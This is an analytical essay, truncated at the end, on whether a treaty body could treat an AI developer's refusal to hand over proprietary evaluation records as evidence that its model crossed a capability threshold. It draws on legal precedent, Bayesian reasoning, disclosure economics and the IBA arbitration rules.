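# Adverse inferences against AI developers who withhold proprietary evidence

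## The question and the terms it depends on

A fact-finder draws an adverse inference when it concludes, from a party's refusal to produce evidence, that the evidence would have been unfavourable to that party. Common-law courts have reasoned this way for about three centuries, mostly in private disputes over money and property. If states agreed by treaty to stop the training of AI systems that become too capable, somebody would have to decide when a system had reached that point, and the company that built it would hold most of the evidence. The company might well withhold that evidence as commercially confidential. Could the decision-maker treat the refusal as a sign that the system is too capable?

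Suppose a treaty obliges its member states to halt the training of any AI system that crosses a capability threshold. Firm A, a developer, trains its models in State A, a treaty member (the host State). The international body that runs the treaty suspects that Firm A's newest, unreleased model has crossed the threshold, and asks for the firm's internal evaluation results and training records. Firm A refuses, saying that the documents are trade secrets and that the model is below the threshold anyway. The body must decide whether to make a threshold finding, a formal decision that the model has crossed the threshold. A mistaken finding would stop a lawful and very expensive project, but wrongly declining to make one would let the training of a dangerous system continue.

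In an ordinary lawsuit, the party that withholds evidence is usually the one that stands to lose. Here the treaty binds State A, but the evidence is withheld by Firm A, a private company subject to State A's law. An adverse inference from the firm's refusal would therefore count, at least formally, against a state that may never have seen the documents.

No such treaty is in force, so there is no settled law on Firm A's position. Any argument about it has to rely on rules made for other purposes, such as the International Bar Association's rules on evidence in arbitration or the rulings of the World Trade Organization (WTO), and on non-binding draft AI treaties.

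### Capability thresholds and limits on computation

A capability-triggered halt requires a developer to stop once a system reaches a specified capability. For example, the treaty might specify the ability to carry out most of an AI laboratory's research without human help, or a score on an agreed set of tests. A limit on training computation instead restricts how much arithmetic the developer performs while building the system, regardless of what the system can do.

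Outsiders can check a computation limit more easily. Suppose a data centre holds 100,000 chips, each can perform 10^15 operations per second, and they run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). An inspector who knows these figures can multiply them to get the training run's maximum size, about 8.6 × 10^26 operations. The real figures leave traces in purchase orders, buildings and electricity bills. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, similarly notes that computing power is physical, detectable and quantifiable, and that about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips come from a single manufacturer, TSMC. But counting chips does not show what they are computing. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computations today, though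 they probably could after five years of serious effort.

A treaty might use a capability threshold because computation is only a proxy for the capabilities that worry people. Harack and colleagues assume, as one of several deliberately pessimistic premises, that better algorithms may drastically raise the capability a developer can get from a given amount of computation. If they are right, a computation limit that is safe one year may be far too high the next. A capability threshold avoids this problem, but nobody can determine a model's abilities from the size of a data center. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that many properties of frontier models are difficult to verify directly, even for their developers.

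### Why the decisive evidence sits with the developer

The evidence that would settle Firm A's case is the unreleased model, the logs of the staff's tests on it, and the measurements they took during training. All of it is on Firm A's servers. Outsiders can test released models, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, regularly does. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) draws on METR's tests of public models and reports that the relevant capabilities are also getting harder to measure. An international body that relied on such tests would have evidence about Firm A's last public model, but the dispute is about the next one.

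In the autumn of 2026, the developer Anthropic let METR study how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, and the study showed how much internal evidence can add. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw: training metrics, the computation spent in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. Mowshowitz argues that, on the public models alone, one could still maintain that the rate of progress had not changed apart from a single jump. Adding the internal models' scores raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9.

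Anthropic's reporting differed between its public and private versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly described the speed-up that AI gave its research as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. If a treaty had set its threshold at a doubling, the public statement would have suggested that Anthropic was clearly below it, even though the private figures showed a very close call. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) similarly finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold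 the company had set for itself, though it agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from those models was low.

Unlike Firm A, Anthropic let an outside evaluator see its confidential evidence. But it kept a right to redact, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Firm A's excuse is nearly the same, and it has some merit. METR also reports that much of the redacted material had multiple plausible interpretations. This is a problem for an adverse inference, which assumes that the withheld documents support one conclusion, because Firm A's documents might support several.

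### Adverse inference and its origin

An adverse inference rests on a guess about motive. A party with helpful evidence normally shows it, so a party that withholds evidence is probably concealing something. USLegal's *Adverse-Inference Rule Law and Legal Definition* explains the rule in much the same way. In Firm A's case, the reasoning is that test results comfortably below the threshold would end the inquiry at once, so the firm would have produced them if it had them.

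Courts attach conditions to this reasoning. Under NCLC's *Sample Jury Instruction Regarding Missing Evidence* (2019), which follows an Illinois model, jurors must believe, among other things, that the party controlled the evidence and could have produced it with reasonable diligence. Firm A plainly meets that condition. A Minnesota instruction, *CIVJIG 12.35 Failure to Produce Evidence* (University of Minnesota, 2001), applies only where the party "fails to give a reasonable explanation", and it is much harder to decide whether trade secrecy is one. Under both instructions, jurors "may" draw the inference but don't have to. The Minnesota drafting committee recommends that judges give no instruction on the subject at all.

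An adverse inference is also only one piece of evidence among others. The treatise section *Adverse Inferences*, which discusses documents that a party has destroyed, treats the inference as circumstantial evidence, an implicit admission that the party's case is weak. The section would exempt a party that destroyed documents in good faith under a valid retention policy. If the international body followed that approach, it would ask why Firm A refused and weigh the refusal alongside everything else it knew.

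Lawyers usually trace adverse inferences to *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case of 1722. A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to have it identified. The apprentice, pretending to weigh it, took out the stones, and after the boy refused an offer of three halfpence he gave back the empty socket. The boy sued the goldsmith. Nobody could value the jewel because the goldsmith did not produce it. Chief Justice Pratt directed the jury to presume the strongest against the goldsmith and award the value of the best jewels, unless he produced the jewel and showed that it was not "of the finest water" (of the best quality). The jury did so. Persey, in *Desert island judgments*, reads the case as a court's refusal to let a more powerful defendant profit from hiding evidence, and connects it with the Latin maxim that all things are presumed against a person who destroys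 evidence.

The ruling is narrower than that maxim. The jury needed no presumption to find that the goldsmith's apprentice had taken something valuable, because the boy had come in with a jewel and left with an empty socket. The presumption applied only to the jewel's value, and the socket limited even that, since the tradesmen who gave evidence estimated the worth of the finest jewel that would fit it. In Firm A's case, an international body would likewise need independent evidence, perhaps from chip counts and the firm's earlier models, of roughly what kind of system the firm could have built. Without it, the body would be relying on the refusal to prove both that a dangerous system existed and how dangerous it was, which *Armory* does not support.

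Later in the century, Lord Mansfield stated a broader maxim in *Blatch v Archer*, that a court should weigh evidence according to what each side had the power to produce or contradict. Sopinka and Lederman's Canadian textbook *The Law of Evidence in Civil Cases* (1974) derives from this maxim the modern rule that a court may draw an inference against a party who fails to give evidence. The legal research company Alexi reproduces the passage.

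### Presumptions, burdens and standards

Pratt's direction was stronger than a modern adverse inference. He told the jurors what they "should" presume unless the goldsmith showed otherwise. This is how a rebuttable presumption works, with a legal rule treating a fact as proved until the other side disproves it. If the treaty presumed that a developer who withholds its records has crossed the threshold, the body would have to find against Firm A unless someone proved that the model was below it. If the treaty only allowed an adverse inference, the body could accept the firm's reasons for refusing and draw no inference.

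The burden of proof is the rule that determines which side loses if the evidence is not enough. In *Burden of Proof and the Prima Facie Case*, Kim quotes a definition for international procedure that requires each party to prove its claims to the tribunal's satisfaction, and points out that the rule matters when the evidence is evenly balanced. In that situation, training continues if the body's investigators must show that Firm A's model crossed the threshold, but stops if Firm A (or State A) must show that the model is below it.

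The standard of proof is a separate matter. It is how convinced the fact-finder must be before it may find a fact. Suppose the refusal and the other evidence together leave the body 60 per cent sure that the model has crossed the threshold. That is enough if the treaty's standard is "more likely than not", but not if it is "clear and convincing evidence". An adverse inference can raise the body's confidence, but it does not change the level required.

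A prima facie case is evidence that is enough to win if the other side does not answer it. The best-known definition in trade law, from the WTO Appellate Body's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)*, is a case that requires the panel to rule for the complaining party unless the defending party effectively refutes it. Suppose investigators can show a very large training run, a public predecessor that fell just short of the threshold, and a statement by a former engineer that the new model does much better. If that amounts to a prima facie case, Firm A loses if it says nothing, and the body need not infer anything about what is in the files. People often call this an adverse inference too, but the finding rests on the investigators' evidence.

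### Where policy stands in December 2026

No international body has the power to make a threshold finding. The UN Scientific Advisory Board discusses a scheme in which developers would notify their own government or "a designated international body" before training a highly capable model, and computing providers would check the notification before granting access. The scheme is still a proposal, and it would not include a ruling on the model's capability.

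The most prominent recent agreement is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, published by the Élysée as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch page lists nine companies as signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and nine governments, which do not include the United States or China. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating models, but they set no common risk limits and leave oversight to national authorities. Developers agree to disclose capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training, though the text does not specify what level of capability would oblige them to use one. The signatories agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings"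 of their evaluations, but Firm A could easily describe its records as sensitive. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the agreement lacks teeth.

Leaders at one developer, OpenAI, proposed something closer to a capability threshold. On 23 November Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Jakub Pachocki had proposed shared limits based on a measure called perplexity. A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which would loosen as safety methods improve, and they want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. As Constantin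 (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title as OpenAI's, *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the plan as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

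Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model assigns a probability p to each token (a word or part of a word) given the ones before it. The loss is the average of −log p over a body of text, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, as though the model were choosing each time among about seven equally likely tokens.

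On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the company's own pretraining loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) notes that laboratories rarely share such data and welcomes work on shared measures. But Kaplan also sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, and any complete scheme for pacing development would have to mitigate them. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so it does not reflect what that stage adds. A treaty body that adopted this measure would therefore need Firm A's later training records as well as its loss curve.

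In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also reports how much of its research AI performs and how it allocates computing power. The company concedes that the world cannot currently see inside AI laboratories, and it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. OpenAI and Anthropic published these numbers voluntarily, from models and records that they control. An international body that wanted the same numbers for Firm A's unreleased model would have to get them from Firm A, or decide what, if anything, to infer from their absence.

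## How much a refusal proves

Firm A's refusal of the international body's request is evidence that it is over the threshold only to the extent that firms over the threshold refuse more often than firms under it. Firms over the threshold have an obvious reason to refuse, but firms under it may have reasons too.

### The calculation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, makes this comparison exact. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is then:

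posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

Suppose that before the body asks for the records, it puts the chance that Firm A's model has crossed the threshold at 20 per cent, or odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Suppose also that 90 per cent of firms over the threshold would refuse, and that 60 per cent of firms under it would too, because their secrets are also valuable. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises the odds to 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, a probability of about 27 per cent. These numbers, like those in all the worked examples below, are illustrative, because no treaty body has ever made such a request and there are no real refusal rates to use.

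Counting firms gives the same answer. Of 100 firms in Firm A's position, 20 are over the threshold, and 18 of them refuse. The other 80 are under it, and 48 of them refuse. So only 18 of the 66 refusals the body receives come from firms over the threshold. It is easy to forget the 48 refusals from firms under the threshold, and someone who thinks only of the 18 out of 20 over it will find a refusal damning.

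Now suppose the treaty offers protected access, meaning any arrangement that lets the body check confidential evidence while limiting who sees it and what information they can take away. Innocent firms (those under the threshold) then have much less to lose by cooperating, so say only 10 per cent still refuse. Firms over the threshold refuse as often as before, because their concern is what the body itself would learn. The ratio rises to 0.9/0.1 = 9, the posterior odds to 2.25, and the probability to about 69 per cent.

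That improvement comes entirely from innocent firms refusing less often. More refusals by firms over the threshold could not have produced it. If all of those firms refused but innocent firms still refused 60 per cent of the time, the ratio would be only 1.67 and the probability 29 per cent. A treaty drafter who wants refusals to be useful evidence should therefore concentrate on removing innocent firms' reasons for refusing.

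The body would normally have other evidence, such as chip counts and a former engineer's statement. Suppose this evidence is five times more probable if the model is over the threshold than if it is under. If the evidence is independent of the refusal, the ratios multiply. The evidence alone gives odds of 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, or about 56 per cent. An ordinary refusal raises the odds to 0.25 × 5 × 1.5 = 1.875, or about 65 per cent, while a refusal of protected access raises them to 0.25 × 5 × 9 = 11.25, or about 92 per cent.

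| Innocent firms that refuse | Likelihood ratio of a refusal | Probability after the refusal | Probability after the refusal and the independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 20% | 56% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 27% | 65% |
| 30% | 3 | 43% | 79% |
| 10% | 9 | 69% | 92% |

*Illustrative figures. The prior is 20 per cent, and 90 per cent of firms over the threshold refuse.*

Independence here means that, among firms on the same side of the threshold, those with incriminating chip counts are no more likely to refuse than the rest. This may well be false, because a firm with an enormous training run probably has more valuable secrets, and so more reason to refuse even if it is innocent. If 80 per cent of innocent firms with such large runs would refuse, the ratio for an ordinary refusal falls from 1.5 to 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, and the combined probability drops from 65 to 58 per cent. A body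 that still multiplied the odds by 1.5 would in effect count the training run twice.

The prior matters just as much. If the body had started at 5 per cent, a refusal of protected access would have raised its estimate only to 32 per cent. In *Armory*, the prior was strong because the socket was empty. Whether 69 or even 92 per cent would justify a threshold finding depends on the standard of proof and on how bad a mistaken halt would be.

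### Why silence can unravel

The calculation assumed that 60 per cent of innocent firms would refuse. Economists have described conditions under which no innocent firm would refuse, so a refusal would prove guilt.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may make any true statement about the number, however vague, or say nothing. If the seller says nothing, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six. The seller foresees this and discloses the true number. The argument holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyers again.

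Buyers don't have to assume the worst from the start. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Smith, shows the process in stages with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 disclosed, the silent ones would average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better to disclose. Those still silent would then average 2.45, so students between 2.45 and 2.9 would disclose too, and so on down to the bottom, in a process economists call unraveling.

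Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a more general version for what he calls a persuasion game, in which an interested party tries to influence a decision-maker by choosing which of its data to report. He suggests regulatory decisions and courtroom battles as applications, though his own example is a salesman who may conceal data but cannot misreport them. Since the salesman could always report everything, he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than the full data would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy will not overestimate quality on average. An estimate that is never too low and is right on average can never be too high, so the salesman gains nothing by concealing data. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

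If this held for Firm A, every innocent firm would produce its records, the likelihood ratio of a refusal would have no upper limit, and the adverse inference would be as good as proof. But the result depends on strong assumptions: disclosure costs nothing, outsiders can verify what the party discloses, lying is impossible, and the decision-maker knows that the party has the information. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

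AI developers only partly satisfy these assumptions. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. A developer's figure for training computation is more like the diamond's weight. A claim that a model cannot do most of a laboratory's research is more like the doctor's claim, because a low test score may only mean that the staff did not try hard to get a high one. An innocent Firm A might open its files and still fail to convince the body, so it has less reason to open them.

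Partial disclosure complicates the inference further. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's many observations. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. Suppose Firm A has 2,000 test results and the body has the staff to study 20. Even an innocent firm would choose its best 20, so doing so would not suggest guilt, but the body would be wrong to treat those 20 as typical.

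### What secrecy does to the inference

Trade secrets conflict most directly with the assumption that disclosure is free. Verrecchia's model of 1983, which Smith presents in a simplified form, adds a fixed cost of disclosure, c. A party whose true value is x now discloses only if x exceeds the value that others would attribute to a silent party by at least c. The cut-off T, below which parties stay silent, satisfies:

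T − c = the average value of all parties below T

To adapt this to Firm A, suppose that developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that a model is over the threshold if its developer scores under 20. Assume that a developer does better when the body attributes a higher score to it. Let c be the loss from disclosure, in points, and T the score below which developers stay silent. The average score below T is T/2, and a developer at T does equally well either way, so T − c = T/2, and T = 2c. If the loss is 40 points, everyone below 80 stays silent, and a quarter of the silent developers are over the threshold. If protected access cuts the loss to 15 points, only developers below 30 stay silent, and two-thirds of them are over the threshold. At 10 points, silence is conclusive because only developers over the threshold stay silent. At 50 or more, nobody discloses, so silence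 is no evidence that a developer is over the threshold.

The two middle results are close to the 27 and 69 per cent in the earlier calculation, but here the refusal rates follow from the cost of disclosure and don't have to be guessed. When the cost is 15 points, the innocent firms that refuse are those scoring between 20 and 30, just under the threshold. A body that treated silence as guilt would therefore mostly misjudge firms close to the threshold.

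*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises Verrecchia's finding that a higher fixed cost of disclosure raises the cut-off. It also summarises a later result that more precise information lowers the cut-off, because withholding precise information does a firm more harm. Tests of AI capability are often imprecise. If developers' records are as ambiguous as much of the material that Anthropic redacted, more of the innocent firms will think disclosure isn't worth the cost.

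Smith mentions a common criticism of the model, that the cost of disclosure should depend on what is disclosed. For AI developers it probably does, since the most capable AI models are likely to contain the most valuable secrets. Firms over the threshold would then refuse more often for purely commercial reasons. A refusal would therefore be some evidence of capability even if Firm A had not considered the treaty at all, and the body could correctly infer that the firm's AI model was over the threshold while misjudging why the firm refused.

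How much disclosure would harm a firm also depends on the type of record. According to Smith, a firm is happy to publish good news that discourages its competitors but tends to withhold good news that encourages them. Revealing a training method that competitors could copy would harm the firm, and Anthropic gave a reason of this kind for its redactions. A score on the treaty's own test is much less useful to a competitor. If Firm A hands over its scores but withholds its methods, the refusal is therefore weak evidence. Trade secrecy is a less complete explanation if the firm withholds its scores too.

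Firms in other industries often withhold such information. Smith cites research showing that companies frequently redact the contracts they must file with the US securities regulator. Other researchers found that managers on calls with investors sometimes refuse to answer questions about amounts, locations and times, and concluded that the managers did not want to reveal proprietary information. These companies were not facing a possible halt to their main project, so the studies don't show how often a firm in Firm A's position would refuse. But they make it hard to believe that innocent parties almost never refuse.

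Most of this theory assumes a single audience. *Selective Disclosure, Expertise Acquisition and Price Informativeness* (Jorgensen, Li and Melumad, 2022) observes that researchers have neglected the choice of whom to disclose to. That choice is crucial for Firm A, because public disclosure would give its secrets to competitors, while disclosure to a few inspectors would only risk a leak. A firm that refuses both therefore has a weaker excuse than one that refuses only public disclosure.

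Grossman's answer to costly disclosure is the warranty. A seller who cannot cheaply prove that a car is well built can promise to pay if it breaks down. In his model, buyers conclude that a seller who offers less than a full warranty is trying to mislead them. Firm A could likewise agree to pay a large penalty if its model proved to be over the threshold after release. An innocent firm that was sure of its tests could make that promise at little expected cost and without opening its files, so refusing to make it would be more suspicious than refusing to produce documents. But a full warranty works by making the buyer indifferent to the product's quality, and no payment would make the body indifferent to whether the training of a dangerous system continues.

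### Whether the firm has the evidence

Unraveling can also fail when disclosure is free. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asks why managers withhold information whose release would not affect their firm's future earnings. In the explanation Smith sets out, outsiders cannot be sure that a manager has the information, and a manager who lacks it cannot prove it. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent and appear uninformed.

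The safety scores show how much this matters. Suppose disclosure costs nothing, but a fraction p of developers never ran the relevant tests and cannot prove that they didn't. Untested developers have an average score of 50, and a fifth of them are over the threshold, as in the whole population. A tested developer discloses if its score is above the average for everyone who is silent, so the cut-off satisfies:

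T = [50p + (1 − p)(T/100)(T/2)] / [p + (1 − p)(T/100)]

If half of the developers are untested, T is about 41, and 28 per cent of the silent developers are over the threshold. If a fifth are untested, T falls to about 31 and the share over the threshold rises to 45 per cent. As p, the untested share, approaches zero, the model returns to full unraveling.

Dye's assumption fits some of Firm A's records much better than others. Nobody would believe that a developer had trained a frontier model without recording its loss or the computation it used. But the developer might truthfully say that it had never run a particular capability test, and it would have a reason not to run one if the treaty punished bad results but not missing ones. Requiring firms to run specified tests and keep the logs would remove this excuse.

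Even partial knowledge of what the firm holds would help the body. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, finds that the cut-off below which firms withhold information falls steadily as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received any. Firm A's silence would be more informative if an inspector could confirm that it ran the test in March, even without seeing the result. Jury instructions that require the missing evidence to be within the party's control also guard against blaming a party for withholding something it never had.

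### Whether people are sceptical enough

All these models assume that decision-makers draw the correct conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in a simple laboratory game. A sender chose whether to disclose private information, and a receiver then had to act on the disclosure or its absence. Both were also asked about their beliefs. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so full unraveling did not occur. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, at least without repeated feedback.

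In a made-up example of this mistake, senders hold numbers from 1 to 5, and only those with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, in equal numbers. A silent sender's number is then 1.5 on average, so a receiver who guesses 2.5 is too generous, and a sender with a 2 who expects that guess is right to stay silent. The senders in the experiment seem to have reasoned this way. How much they withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. A developer's lawyers would presumably be at least as good at judging how lenient the international body is.

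The experiment alone does not justify making the body more suspicious, because the participants played a simplified game in a laboratory, while the body has a professional staff and months to examine a file. Expert fact-finders may have learned to be wary of silence. They may also be too suspicious, if they spend their careers among parties with something to hide and forget how many innocent firms protect their secrets. The experiment does not show which is more likely.

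The lack of feedback is more worrying. The body would decide few cases, and after a halt it might never learn whether the model had been over the threshold, so its members would have little chance to correct a bad habit. Writing down the two refusal rates before deciding would at least force them to consider how often innocent firms refuse, though it would not make the rates accurate.

### A firm that refuses every request

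Suppose Firm A replies that it never gives internal records to any outside body. If that is true, it would have refused whether its model was over the threshold or under it. Both refusal rates are 100 per cent, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20 per cent. Independent evidence keeps its full weight, so the chip counts and the engineer's statement would still raise the probability to 56 per cent.

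A firm can have respectable reasons for a policy of never disclosing. Smith notes that in Verrecchia's model, disclosure does not change the average price firms receive, so they gain nothing from the money they spend on it. A firm would therefore prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. Governments can also have other reasons for obstructing outsiders. Iraq's government obstructed weapons inspectors for years, yet searchers found no stockpiles of banned weapons after the 2003 invasion.

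A policy of refusing every request is hard to keep. Once Firm A has an excellent result, it will be tempted to make an exception, and a policy with exceptions for good news is just selective disclosure. The body should therefore check the firm's record. If Firm A refused ten earlier requests about models that turned out to be well under the threshold, its claim to refuse every request is credible and the new refusal proves very little. If it regularly publishes reassuring test results, or let evaluators see its last model but not this one, the claim is false and the body can weigh the refusal as it ordinarily would.

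In many cases the body will be unsure whether the policy is genuine, and even moderate doubt weakens the inference a great deal. Suppose it sees an even chance that the policy is genuine, whichever side of the threshold the model is on. If the policy is not genuine, the firm behaves like the others that are offered protected access, refusing 90 per cent of the time if the model is over the threshold and 10 per cent if it is under. The overall refusal rates are then 95 and 55 per cent, a ratio of about 1.7. A refusal would raise the body's estimate of the chance that the model is over the threshold to only 30 per cent, compared with 69 per cent if it were sure the policy was not genuine.

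This gives every developer a reason to announce a blanket policy, and developers that expect to cross the threshold have the strongest reason. The date of the announcement therefore matters. A policy that Firm A adopted years before the treaty is almost no evidence of anything. If the firm adopted it a month after its new model finished training, the adoption is suspicious, because the firm already knew what it would be hiding. But dates reveal little about a firm that has always refused everyone. To learn about that firm's model, the body needs other evidence, or a rule that penalizes refusal regardless of what it proves.

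### A firm that expects the inference

The refusal rates in the calculation depend on what firms expect the body to do. Suppose that cooperating would cost an innocent Firm A $2 billion in exposed secrets, that a halt would cost it $10 billion, and that its records would clear it. Firm A then does better by refusing unless that raises the chance of a halt by more than 20 percentage points. A known practice of ignoring refusals can sustain itself, because innocent firms will refuse freely and their refusals will deserve to be ignored. A known practice of giving refusals heavy weight can also sustain itself, because most innocent firms will cooperate and the remaining refusals will deserve the weight.

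One reason to announce the inference in advance is that the warning should lead fewer innocent firms to refuse, which should raise the likelihood ratio. A firm over the threshold is certain to face a halt if it discloses honestly, so it loses nothing by refusing. An innocent firm that knows how the body will treat a refusal can avoid the consequences by cooperating. Some innocent firms will still refuse, perhaps because they distrust the inspectors or would rather take the risk than reveal their secrets.

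The warning also changes what firms over the threshold do. Grossman and Milgrom rule out lying, so in their models a party with bad news can only disclose it or keep quiet. A real developer could also run the tests carelessly, train the model to do badly on them, or hand over a selection of files that looks complete. These options become more attractive if refusal is sure to bring a halt.

In the example of 100 firms, suppose that under the announced rule 5 per cent of the 80 innocent firms refuse and the rest produce clean records. Of the 20 firms over the threshold, 6 refuse and 14 produce records that misleadingly look clean. A refusal is still strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.05 = 6 and a posterior probability of 60 per cent. But the body now receives only 10 refusals, and most of the firms it is looking for are among the 90 that seem to have cooperated. If Firm A is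 one of those 90, the chance that its model is over the threshold is still about 16 per cent, only slightly lower than the 20 per cent before the body asked.

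## How arbitration tribunals treat documents a party will not produce

Arbitrators are private decision-makers whom the parties to a dispute choose instead of a court. They regularly face the problem that the international body would have with Firm A, because they have few ways to make anyone hand over documents. *Adverse Inferences in International Arbitral Practice* (Greenberg and Lautenschlager, 2011) points out that a tribunal cannot hold a party in contempt or have the police search its offices. It can make the party pay more of the costs of the case, but that does little for an opponent who lost because the evidence was missing. The other option is an adverse inference, and lawyers have worked out in some detail when a tribunal may draw one.

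### The IBA Rules

Most discussions start from the *IBA Rules on the Taking of Evidence in International Arbitration* (IBA, 2021), which the International Bar Association adopted in their current form in December 2020. The Rules are not law and apply only where the parties have agreed to use them or the tribunal has decided to. Either may adopt some parts and change others. In a 2025 case at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states, the tribunal said it could take guidance from the Rules but was not bound by them.

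Tribunals can also draw adverse inferences without the Rules. Van Houtte (2009), in *Adverse Inferences in International Arbitration*, treats this power as part of an arbitrator's general task of weighing evidence. Greenberg and Lautenschlager examined 33 International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) awards (final decisions) from 2004 to 2010 in which a party had asked for an inference. Tribunals expressly considered the Rules, then in earlier versions, in only three of them. For Firm A's case, the Rules are useful mainly as a sequence of steps that a treaty could copy. Unless a treaty adopted them, neither the firm nor the international body would have to follow them.

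### From request to inference

Suppose the treaty copied the Rules, with the international body as the tribunal, and its investigators and Firm A as the parties. The investigators would begin with a written request. Under Article 3(3), they must identify a particular document, or a narrow and specific category of documents that they reasonably believe to exist. They must also explain why the documents are relevant to the case and material to its outcome, and why they think Firm A has them. They would have a good chance of getting the logs of the firm's March tests of whether its new model could do AI research unaided, but a request for everything the firm has written about the model would fail. The Rules define a document broadly enough to include programs and data of any kind, so the investigators could arguably ask for the model itself.

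Firm A must then hand over the documents or object in writing by a deadline, giving a reason that the Rules recognise. The tribunal may invite the two sides to settle the objection themselves. If they can't, either side can ask for a ruling. The tribunal may order production if the documents bear on an issue that could affect the outcome, none of the permitted objections applies, and the request was specific enough.

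If Firm A disobeys the order, Article 9(6) allows the tribunal to "infer that such document would be adverse to the interests of that Party". Article 9(7) allows the same inference about other evidence, including testimony, so the tribunal could draw one if Firm A's head of testing ignored an order to appear. But in the ICC awards that Greenberg and Lautenschlager studied, no tribunal established a fact solely from a witness's absence.

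Firm A could also face an adverse inference if it ignores the request. If it misses the deadline for objections and fails "without satisfactory explanation" to produce the documents, Article 9(6) seems to allow an inference even though the tribunal never ordered production. Van Houtte notes that one could also read the Rules as always requiring an order. Greenberg and Lautenschlager expect most tribunals to give the silent party another chance, and every inference in their sample followed an order.

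The phrase "without satisfactory explanation" appears in the part of Article 9(6) about requests that the party did not oppose, but not in the part about documents that the tribunal has ordered it to produce. Article 9(7) has the same structure. Read literally, the text gives Firm A no chance to excuse itself once the body has made an order. The passage on adverse inferences in the IBA's *Commentary on the revised text of the 2020 IBA Rules* (IBA, 2021) does not settle the point. It describes both articles as permitting an inference when a party fails to produce what the tribunal required. Van Houtte, writing about the same wording in an earlier version, applies the phrase to both situations. So do the law firm Corrs and McInerney (2024) in *Australian Arbitration Week Recap*, a report on a panel of practitioners. The disagreement has little practical effect because a tribunal "may" draw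 the inference but does not have to. Even on the literal reading, the body could hear Firm A's explanation and draw no inference.

### When the objection is secrecy

Firm A would object under Article 9(2)(e), which excludes evidence on "grounds of commercial or technical confidentiality" that the tribunal finds compelling. The IBA's commentary gives the example of a dispute between competitors, where a party may reasonably worry about revealing its know-how, trade secrets or business plans. It also mentions cases where the other side's past conduct suggests it would leak the documents. Firm A's investigators are not its competitors, so its best argument would be the risk of a leak. Article 9(2)(f) separately protects politically sensitive evidence, including material a government has classified as secret. State A could classify the records to shield the firm, but the body would still have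 to find that ground compelling.

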